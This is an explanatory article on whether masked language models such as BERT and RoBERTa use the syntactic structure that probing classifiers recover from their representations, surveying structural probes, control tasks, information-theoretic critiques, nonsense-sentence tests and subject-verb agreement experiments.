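# Do masked language models use the syntax they encode?

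## Masked language models, syntax, and the difference between encoding and using

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides of each gap. The best known is BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which researchers at Google released in 2018. The network represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Small classifiers can recover much of the sentence's grammar from these vectors, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. This does not show that the network uses that grammar, and the evidence conflicts on whether it does so when it fills a gap or judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

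### From a sentence to layers of vectors

BERT splits text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It represents each piece in the input as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or the second of two texts. Only the position vector encodes word order. Without it, "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" would be the same collection of vectors.

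A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. In each layer, several "attention heads" compute for every word a weighted average over all the words in the input, with weights that depend on the vectors. The layer combines the heads' outputs, passes them through a small network and sends the result to the next layer. By the middle of the stack, the vector for "doctor" therefore also carries information about "paid" and "actor". A word's *representation* at a given layer is the vector the model computes there for the word in its sentence. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The base version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million adjustable weights, and the large version has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million adjustable weights.

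Devlin and colleagues trained the network on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. In each stretch of text, they picked 15% of the word pieces at random, replaced 80% of those with a mask marker, swapped 10% for a random piece and left 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every picked piece because the marker doesn't appear when the model is later used. At each picked position, the network assigns a probability to every piece in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make the original piece more probable. For example, if "paid" is masked in "The doctor paid the actor", training raises the probability of "paid" in that position. A second objective, next-sentence prediction, trains the network to predict whether the second of two texts followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. Neither objective uses grammatical labels, so any syntax in the representations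 is there because it helped with these predictions, or as a by-product of something else that did.

RoBERTa, the other model that recurs in this literature, keeps BERT's design but changes the training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained it on over 160 gigabytes of text, up from 16 for BERT, in batches of 8,000 sequences, up from 256. They also chose new masks each time they reused a text, dropped next-sentence prediction and enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 pieces. They concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". Because the two architectures are nearly the same, differences between the models on a test of syntax probably come from how much they were trained and on what data.

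Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, the *downstream task*. Every input to BERT begins with a special classification marker, which has a vector at each layer like any word. Call its final vector *C*. Fine-tuning adds a single matrix *W*, with one row per possible answer, and computes

softmax(*C W*ᵀ),

which gives a probability for each answer. For a task with three answers, the base model gains 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights beside its 110 million old ones, and training then adjusts all of them together. The added classifier receives only *C*. A grammatical relation may be perfectly recoverable from the vectors of "doctor" and "paid" and still make no difference to *C*.

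### Dependency trees

Most of the experiments describe syntax with dependency trees. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the link. For "The doctor paid the actor" it runs as follows:

- "paid" is the root and depends on nothing;
- "doctor" depends on "paid", as its subject;
- "actor" depends on "paid", as its object;
- each "the" depends on the noun that follows it.

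In "The actor paid the doctor" the words are the same, but the two nouns trade places, and the structure now makes "actor" the subject and "doctor" the object. The unlabeled links are identical in the two sentences (second word to third, fifth word to third), and only the labels distinguish who paid from who was paid. A method that recovers links without labels can therefore score perfectly on both sentences without identifying who paid.

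The trees come from treebanks, collections of sentences that people have annotated by hand. The most widely used annotation scheme, Universal Dependencies, had treebanks for 90 languages when *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) described its second version. It is one of several schemes, which can analyze the same phrase differently. In "from the room", the head of the phrase is the noun in Universal Dependencies but the preposition in a rival scheme.

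Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, a critical review of this research, also distinguish syntactic structure from the devices that signal it. English mostly signals the subject by position, while Finnish uses a case ending, so a Finnish speaker can rearrange the words without changing who did what. An experimenter who scrambles an English sentence therefore damages one signal of structure among several, which is not quite the same as testing for structure.

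### The tasks

Five of the recurring downstream tasks come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine English tasks built from existing datasets. GLUE also includes a sixth, the Winograd schema, in converted form. Hector Levesque proposed the original challenge in 2011 as a test of common sense. By 2019, fine-tuned language models exceeded 90% accuracy on it, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

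The other two datasets are designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, noticed that the Quora collection contains only about 1,000 question pairs with exactly the same words, and that 80% of these are paraphrases. Training on it gives a model little evidence that "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" differ in meaning, so they built a dataset full of such pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a similar test set for inference, called HANS.

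| Task | Question to answer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does the first sentence (the premise) entail the second (the hypothesis), contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 training pairs |
| RTE | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, yes or no? | 2,500 training pairs |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 training pairs |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 training sentences |
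| CoLA | Is this string of words a grammatical English sentence? | 8,500 training sentences |
| PAWS | Are two sentences with almost the same words paraphrases? | 108,463 pairs in all |
| HANS | Does the premise entail a hypothesis made of the premise's own words? | 30,000 test pairs |
| Winograd schemas | What does the pronoun refer to in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big"? (With "small" for "big", the answer changes.) | 285 in the original set |

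These tasks differ in how much grammar they require. CoLA tests whether sentences are grammatical, while a film review that contains the word "tedious" is usually negative, whatever its syntax.

### Encoding and using

The classifiers that recover grammar from a model's vectors are called probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. An experimenter runs annotated sentences through a trained model, without changing it, and collects the representations at some layer. The experimenter then trains a second, usually much smaller model to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from those representations, and tests it on sentences it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the model *encodes* the property.

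A model *uses* a property if changing only that property in its representations would change its output. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, give a formal version. Cut the network at layer *k*. The lower layers turn a sentence into a representation *z*, part of which, *z*_dep, carries the dependency structure, and the upper layers *M*ₖ₊ turn *z* into an answer. The model uses the structure if

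∇_(*z*_dep) *M*ₖ₊(*z*) ≠ 0,

that is, if a small change to the structural part of *z* moves the answer. Taken literally this is a weak condition, since any nudge in any direction would satisfy it. A convincing experiment also has to show that the answer moves the way the grammar says it should.

A model can encode syntax without using it. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT on MNLI and then gives it the premise "The doctor paid the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which the premise does not entail. Suppose too that a probe on the middle layers correctly labels "doctor" as the subject of the first sentence and "actor" as the subject of the second, so the model encodes who paid whom. The classifier on top may still depend only on whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In that case it would output "entailment", and the output would stay the same if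 an experimenter swapped the encoded subject and object in the middle layers.

A surface cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but fails in general, is called a *shortcut*. This one usually works on MNLI, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. If the hypothesis had been "The actor was paid by the doctor", a model that checks only whether the main words recur would have been correct. Good accuracy on ordinary test data therefore cannot establish that a model uses syntax, and neither can a good probe score.

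*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats extractability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. A model cannot rely on information that its representations lack, though a probe can fail to find information that is there. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, quote a remark by Ian Tenney and colleagues that makes this point about probes and adds that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the representations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) relies on the same distinction between encoding and use in a study of how networks respond to further training.

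### The argument that framed the question

*A Primer in BERTology* surveyed over 150 studies of BERT, and its short passage on syntax described the puzzle in the form that later work took up. Rogers and colleagues collected evidence that BERT has syntactic knowledge. Probes recover dependency links from its representations, and when BERT fills a gap it tends to make the verb agree with its subject, even in meaningless sentences and across intervening clauses. But BERT also seemed insensitive to malformed input. Citing *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019), they reported that BERT's predictions did not change when Ettinger shuffled or cut the sentences, although her accuracy figures do fall.

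To reconcile this, they suggested that either BERT's syntactic knowledge is incomplete or BERT does not need it for its tasks. They thought the second more likely because Glavaš and Vulić (2020), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding?*, had found that training models to parse before fine-tuning them made little difference to task performance.

That reason is weaker than it looks, because training in parsing could fail to help either if the tasks don't require syntax or if the model was already using the syntax it needed. Kulmizev and Nivre mention both readings of such results. They also distinguish whether a model *does* learn some aspect of syntax, whether it *can*, and whether it *has to* in order to do well, which the word "need" tends to conflate. Whether a model uses syntax is a further question, since it might do so where the words alone would be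 enough, or fail to do so where syntax is necessary, as with the doctor and the actor.

One sound positive result shows that a model can learn a piece of syntax, but Kulmizev and Nivre point out that failures, however many, don't rule this out. If teaching a model to parse doesn't improve its performance, that shows only that those particular trees, taught in that way, didn't help on those tasks.

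### Six candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed or implied at least six explanations for why a model would appear to encode syntax that it does not use. Some researchers accept that the model does not use the syntax, while others attribute the appearance to the measurement.

- The tasks do not require syntax, because the identity of the words is enough to get most answers right.
- Word meanings already reveal the structure. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, give the example of "chef", "onion" and "chopped", from which anyone can guess who did the chopping; order becomes decisive only in the rare sentence where the onion does it.
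- Fine-tuning fails to connect the syntax to the task. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT most likely had information about subjects and objects, and that MNLI did not make clear how it bears on inference.
- Parsers' trees are the wrong kind of structure. A model might rely on some other analysis of the sentence, and then adding treebank-style trees, or taking them away, would test for the wrong thing.
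- The probe reads a copy that the model does not use. Tucker and colleagues imagine a representation that holds the same parse twice, with the probe relying on one copy and the upper layers on the other; an experimenter who altered only the probe's copy would see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model ignores syntax.
- The probe overstates what the model encodes. As Belinkov explains, a flexible probe can memorise patterns from its own training data, so that part of its score reflects the probe itself and the model has less syntax to use than the score suggests.

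## What probes recover from BERT, and what a probe score can show

A probe for whole dependency trees needs a way to compare a tree, which is a set of links between words, with the list of vectors a model uses to represent a sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, compared them by distance, and their structural probe became the standard evidence that BERT encodes syntax.

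### The structural probe

The distance between two words in a syntax tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The doctor paid the actor", "doctor" and "paid" are 1 apart, "doctor" and "actor" are 2 apart, and the two articles are 4 apart. The full set of distances determines the unlabeled tree, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. Tree distance can differ a lot from how far apart the words are in the sentence. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language account of the method, Hewitt gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but 4 links from it in the tree, while "chef" is only 1 link from "was".

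The probe consists of a single matrix *B*. For two words with vectors *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ it computes a squared distance:

*d*_B(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)² = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)).

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by *B*, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares. The matrix matters because a representation has to hold much more than syntax, and *B* can discard the rest. For example, three invented vectors could be "doctor" = (1, 0, 5), "paid" = (0, 0, 2) and "actor" = (0, 1, 9), with a *B* that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

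| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance without *B* | Squared distance with *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, paid | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| paid, actor | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| doctor, actor | 2 | 18 | 2 |

The procedure for turning distances into a tree joins the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and skips any link that would close a loop. It wrongly attaches "actor" to "doctor" without *B*, but attaches both nouns to the verb with *B*.

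Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because that worked better in practice, and geometry gives a reason to expect this. If a verb has three dependents, each must be 1 away from the verb and 2 away from the other dependents. This is impossible with ordinary distances in Euclidean space, but possible with squared distances if the directions from the verb to its dependents are at right angles to one another.

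Training adjusts *B*, and leaves BERT alone, to minimise

Σ_s (1/|*s*|²) Σ_(i,j) | *d*_T(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − *d*_B(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)² |,

where *d*_T is the number of links between two words in the annotated tree and |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence. The division stops long sentences, which contain many more pairs, from dominating. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed collection of newspaper text. Hewitt and Manning also trained another matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matched its depth, meaning its number of links from the root. Of two linked words the deeper one is the dependent, so depth supplies the direction that distance leaves out.

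They ran the same probe on several baselines, most of them built from ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses a recurrent network instead of attention.

| Representations | Links recovered (UUAS) | Correlation with true distances | Root identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: join each word to its neighbour | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| The same, averaged over nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
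| The same, passed through an untrained network | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

Almost half of all English links join neighbouring words, so a probe can recover those very easily. The probe recovers about 60% of links even from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Only the last 23 points or so of BERT-large's score therefore need explaining. But those points are hard to dismiss, because the probe is a single matrix and failed on vectors without context. It also stopped improving once *B* had 64 or 128 output dimensions, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024.

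Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deeper network trained as a parser would surely score higher, but they wanted to know whether the geometry of the vectors itself matches the tree. Their distance probe recovers neither the labels nor the directions of the links between words, so it cannot show who paid whom. Later probes add this information. The one in *Sort by Structure* (2022) has an extra matrix for labels, and *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) proposes a probe that also captures the type and direction of a link.

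*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reviews later work that strengthens the finding, in which a single linear probe reconstructed tree distances in every language tested, using a multilingual version of BERT. It also reviews a result that complicates the finding. In most languages, BERT and ELMo scored better on Universal Dependencies than on a more surface-oriented annotation scheme. A low probe score may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the model's analysis of a sentence and the annotators'.

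### Which layers encode what

The structural probe works best on layers in the middle of BERT's stack or a little above it, and other probes give similar results. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave a classifier the vectors of one or two stretches of text and trained it to name a category or a relation, such as "subject". The classifier learned how much weight to give each layer of BERT-large. It relied on the lowest layers for parts of speech, and on progressively higher layers for phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network.

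Tenney and colleagues also added layers one at a time and measured the improvement from each. Most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, although the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Their explanation is that many examples can be guessed from shallow word statistics in the early layers, and only the harder ones need the later layers. The order of tasks across layers is also an average, and individual sentences can differ from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe first labelled Toronto as a city. It changed this to an organisation, the sports team, only after the layers at which it identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

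Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran ten probes on every layer of BERT-base and compared each score with that of an untrained BERT. The probe for sentence length scored highest at layer 3 (96.2%) and fell to 69.5% at layer 12. The probe for the sequence of top-level phrases peaked at layer 7 (84.1%), 39.5 points above the untrained network. The depth of the syntax tree was much harder to recover, with a best score of 41.3%, only 13 points above the untrained network.

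Average probe scores can hide poor performance on difficult sentences. Jawahar and colleagues masked the verb of a sentence and trained a classifier to predict from the masked verb's vector whether the verb should be singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, the classifier was 95.7% accurate using layer 8. Accuracy fell to 75.7% with one such noun, and with four, no layer exceeded 49%.

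In another test, a small network had to imitate BERT's sentence vector by combining word vectors according to each word's position. Positions in a syntax tree gave the closest imitation at most layers, though the differences were small. At layer 7, the error was 0.0179 with real trees, 0.0201 with plain left-to-right positions and 0.0237 with random trees.

A probe that finds the subject might only have learned a rule such as "take the first noun". Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, designed a test to distinguish such rules from grammar. They trained a classifier to pick out the main auxiliary verb in sentences like "the cat will sleep", where the main auxiliary is also the first one. Then they tested it on sentences like "the cat that can meow will sleep", where the first auxiliary is "can" and the main one is "will". The classifier received one word's vector at a time, so it could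 not compare words. With vectors from layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base, it was nearly perfect on the test sentences, although the training sentences also fit the rule "take the first auxiliary".

A word's numerical position in the sentence was easy to recover from layers 1 to 3 and much harder from layer 4 onwards. Structure seems to become more accessible as word order becomes less so, but the result did not hold for every construction. The classifier identified the subject of "the queen bee can sting" almost perfectly on the later layers of BERT-base but with below 50% accuracy on BERT-large, which Lin and colleagues could not explain. It did poorly on both models with "the queen's bee can sting", perhaps because "'s" can also be short for "is", which would make "queen" look like a subject.

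### Memorisation and control tasks

A probe can score well on any vectors that let it recognise individual words, by memorising from its training examples that "doctor" is a noun, for instance. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "doctor" might carry tag 17 of 45 wherever it occurred. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Linguistic knowledge does not help with these control tasks, so a probe can do well only by memorising. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

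| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Head of each word, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Head of each word, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The probe in the last row learned the arbitrary rule slightly better than the grammar. It could therefore have memorised a great deal, so we can learn little about the representation from the 92.3% score alone, though this does not prove that the probe learned the grammar by rote. Smaller probes are more informative. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of the part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6.

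Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave better part-of-speech accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Since words are easier to identify from the first layer, its small lead may have come from memorisation. The experiments all used ELMo, so these numbers don't carry over to BERT, but the same caution applies to any comparison of BERT's layers by accuracy alone. The structural probe is less vulnerable to memorisation than most, because its poor result on vectors without context shows that it gains little from recognising words.

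Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) scores its probes against both random labels and random directions. But control tasks have a weakness, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) illustrates with a probe that reached 74.5% on a random part-of-speech task. That score made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although a different test had ranked it the most selective. The paper's explanation is that a control task does not isolate the probe, because the representation may itself contain what the random task requires, most obviously the identity of each word.

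### Is everything encoded anyway?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the question behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes structure or the probe has just learned the task, and in terms of information these are the same thing. Let *T* be a grammatical label and *R* a representation. The information that *R* carries about *T* is

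*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's errors give an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. By this reasoning an experimenter should choose the most accurate probe, however complex.

The same definition leads to an awkward theorem. Call the sentence *S*. Two different sentences will practically never receive exactly the same vectors, so someone with unlimited computing power could work back from the vectors to the sentence. Processing can lose information but never create it, which gives

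*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = *I*(*T*; *S*).

The first and last terms are equal, so all of them are, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it also holds for an untrained network that gives each sentence its own vectors. If "encode" meant only "contain information about", BERT would encode every property that anyone can compute from a sentence.

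Networks can still differ in how easily a probe extracts the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as the sensible way to interpret probing and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but do not supply one. *Pareto Probing* (2020) moves toward a definition by scoring a probe's accuracy and complexity together, on the grounds that a researcher can game either alone.

A simple probe also bears on use because it tests whether a property is easy to extract. Each BERT layer begins by multiplying its input vectors by matrices, so if one matrix can recover a property, the next layer could pick it out in a single step. The next layer might not be able to extract a property that requires a deep network. The structural probe's result therefore makes it plausible that the upper layers could use the tree, but it doesn't show that they do.

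Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five. In several of the others, BERT's estimated advantage was negative, which is impossible in theory, so even their best probes had missed some information. For the labels on dependency links, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12%.

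That figure understates the difference. In English, the uncertainty about a label was 4.48 bits initially, 1.00 given the fastText vectors and 0.45 given BERT's. The gain of 0.55 bits is 12% of the initial uncertainty but more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. Most labels are easy to guess from the two words involved, and BERT helps with the rest.

### Nonsense sentences

If two words alone often reveal their relation, a syntactic probe may be measuring knowledge of word meanings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". In the test sentences of an English treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords wherever they had one with the same grammatical form. Their list held 1,361 pseudowords, including inflected forms. The trees stayed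 the same, so a probe that had learned to extract only syntax should do equally well on both versions.

They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which predicts each next word from left to right. Both probes did worse on nonsense sentences for all three models. The attachment scores of one, a "perceptron probe" that resembles the structural probe but is trained to predict links instead of distances, fell by an average of 15.4 points across the models. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than the strongest set of context-free vectors.

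The other was the structural probe, which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. Their baseline here ignored the words and always output the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 ended up at 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by joining each word to its neighbour.

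This shows that the probes benefit from meaning, but not that BERT lacks syntax. The probes were trained only on ordinary sentences, so they may have learned to rely on cues that the nonsense removed, leaving other cues in BERT's vectors unused. The pseudowords were also new to BERT, which may have analyzed the sentences less well than it would with real words. For that reason, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about BERT. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but the researchers had too few pseudowords to do so. BERT's 20-point lead under the perceptron probe suggests that much structure remains accessible when most content words mean nothing, although word endings and function words such as "the" still offer clues.

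They also objected that there are too few possible unlabeled trees. Five words can form only 125 different undirected trees, and some are far more common than others, so a probe can score better by guessing the usual shapes. Adding directions and the 36 labels of Universal Dependencies raises the number of possible trees for five words to more than one billion. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same concern in recent models and examines how much the structural probe's predictions depend on the distance between words, their depth in the tree and how predictable they are.

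### Properties that the task never needed

Even if a probe passes all these checks and the property is easy to extract, the property may be of no use to the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by training models on inference data in which a property could not help. They selected the 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which the main verbs of both premise and hypothesis were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish entailment from contradiction. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random samples of MNLI, then probed all the models for tense and number.

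Probes recovered a property almost as well when it had been uninformative in the model's training. For a model that adds up word vectors, the tense probe reached 82.4% when the model was trained on ordinary data and 82.2% when it was trained on past-tense data only. For a recurrent network, the figures were 80.4% and 78.4%. Guessing would give 50%.

Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the tense probe's score fell to between 60% and 64%, which was still above chance and about the same for both kinds of training data. They also used an artificial task in which models had to compare the first letters of two strings made of *a* and *b*, and they inserted a meaningless *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe could tell which strings contained the *c* at a rate well above chance.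 Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

None of these models was BERT, but their situation closely resembles that of a fine-tuned BERT. Pretraining encourages BERT to represent tense, number and perhaps whole trees, because they help it predict hidden words. A probe that finds syntax in BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI may be recovering something BERT learned in pretraining but doesn't use for inference. The experiment shows that a probe score could not reveal this if it happened with BERT's syntax, but it doesn't show that it does happen.

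A probe can recover whether the subject is singular or plural from BERT's vector for any word in the sentence. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, intervened on these vectors and found that BERT uses this information only in the subject and the words that agree with it; the same information in other words did not affect the verb. The probing metrics they tried could not distinguish the information BERT uses from the information it doesn't.

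### Probe scores and grammar tests in 32 models

If probe scores measured grammatical ability, models with higher scores should make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 openly available models with up to 8 billion weights. Manning, who helped invent the structural probe, was a co-author.

Only four of the 32 models are masked language models: two sizes of RoBERTa and two of DeBERTa v2, a later relative of BERT. BERT itself is not included. Three more are versions of ELECTRA, which has a similar architecture but learns to spot replaced words instead of filling gaps. Another 21, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, predict text from left to right. The last four are versions of T5, which combines an encoder with a text generator.

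The researchers trained three syntactic probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the vectors, and a probe that predicts each word's head and therefore the direction of links. They first subtracted each word's context-free vector from its vector in the model to reduce the influence of meaning. They chose the best layer on newspaper text and then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences of BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has an acceptable sentence, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", and an unacceptable one, such as "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Masked models do not assign a probability to a whole sentence, so the usual substitute is to hide each word in turn and add up the log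 probabilities of the hidden words.

With one data point per model, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the line

accuracy on BLiMP = β₀ + β₁ × attachment score + error.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, rotated and rescaled | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the slopes is statistically significant, and the attachment scores account for at most 5% of the variation in accuracy. Among the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement, the rule that "himself" or "herself" must match the person it refers to, gave a significant result after correction for multiple tests. That result held for the structural probe and its variant but not for the probe that predicts heads. Subject-verb agreement, which ought to depend heavily on the tree, gave no significant result.

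They had also planned for the possibility that probe scores and grammar scores would rise together, which could happen simply because better models have better representations in every respect. They trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are according to GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. This probe has no syntactic content, yet its scores significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, with an adjusted *R*² of 0.30. A single significant result for the syntactic probes is therefore weak evidence that encoding syntax improves a model's grammar scores.

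Attachment scores average over all links, but one link usually determines which sentence in a BLiMP pair is grammatical. In the example, the crucial link joins "prints" to "aggravate". For four difficult sets, two on subject-verb agreement and two on the link between a question word and its verb, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the crucial link in the same sentences in which the model chose correctly. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes disagreed in 40% to 60% of cases for most models, while a coin toss would disagree with the model's choices about half the time. In only 8 of the 67 sets did at least five models have significantly higher whole-sentence attachment scores on the sentences they judged correctly.

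These results undermine the practice of ranking models by probe score. They are less decisive about whether models use the syntax they encode, partly because the estimates are imprecise. The reported slope and *p*-value for the structural probe imply a 95% interval for the slope from roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so ten extra points of attachment score could go with three extra points of accuracy, or with none. The four data points for masked models are too few to support any conclusion about those models.

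More importantly, a comparison between models cannot show what happens inside any one of them. Suppose all 32 models relied on an encoded tree to choose their verbs. Their probe scores could still vary with how closely the tree fits a squared distance, which would not affect the choice of verb, and differences in vocabulary and training data could change the choice of verb without necessarily changing the probe score. With enough variation of both kinds, the correlation would vanish even though every model used its syntax. A strong correlation would also have proved little, since general model quality might have produced it.

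The test of single links comes closer to showing whether the model uses syntax, because it compares the probe and the model sentence by sentence. But the probe might miss a link that the upper layers use, or find a copy of the link that they don't use. Agarwal and colleagues point out that they made no interventions. To learn whether a model uses the link between "prints" and "aggravate", an experimenter has to change the sentence or the vectors and see whether the model's predicted verb changes too.

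## What BERT predicts when its input is scrambled or cut

Changing a sentence is easier than changing the vectors inside a network. An experimenter hides one word, alters the rest of the input and compares the probabilities the pretrained model assigns to candidates for the hidden word. This requires neither a probe nor fine-tuning, so the result does not depend on what a probe has learned. But most alterations change more than the syntax, which makes the results hard to interpret.

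### Agreement between subject and verb

An agreement test checks whether a model gives the grammatical form of a verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, ran such tests on both sizes of BERT, using sentences from three earlier studies of recurrent networks. In a sentence like "The doctors who paid the actor live nearby", he masked "live" and compared BERT's scores for "live" and "lives". "Actor" is a distractor, a noun of the opposite number between the subject and its verb.

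| Sentences | Number | BERT-base correct | BERT-large correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one distractor | 24,031 | 97% | 97% |
| Wikipedia, two distractors | 4,414 | 97% | 97% |
| Wikipedia, three distractors | 946 | 96% | 96% |
| Wikipedia, four distractors | 254 | 97% | 96% |
| Meaningless sentences | 383 | 83% | 80% |

A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun before it would get all of these Wikipedia sentences wrong. Matching the verb to the first noun would often work, but neither rule could produce both of BERT-large's scores on hand-built sentences like "the game that the guard hates is bad". BERT-large chose the correct form of verbs like "hates", whose subject is the second noun, in 99% of pairs. For verbs like "is", which come after the whole clause, it was correct in 85%, the same as the human participants in an earlier study.

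The Wikipedia result also shows that a probe can underestimate a model. With four distractors, the classifier that Jawahar and colleagues trained on BERT-base's vectors never exceeded 49% accuracy, while BERT-base's own predictions were correct 97% of the time.

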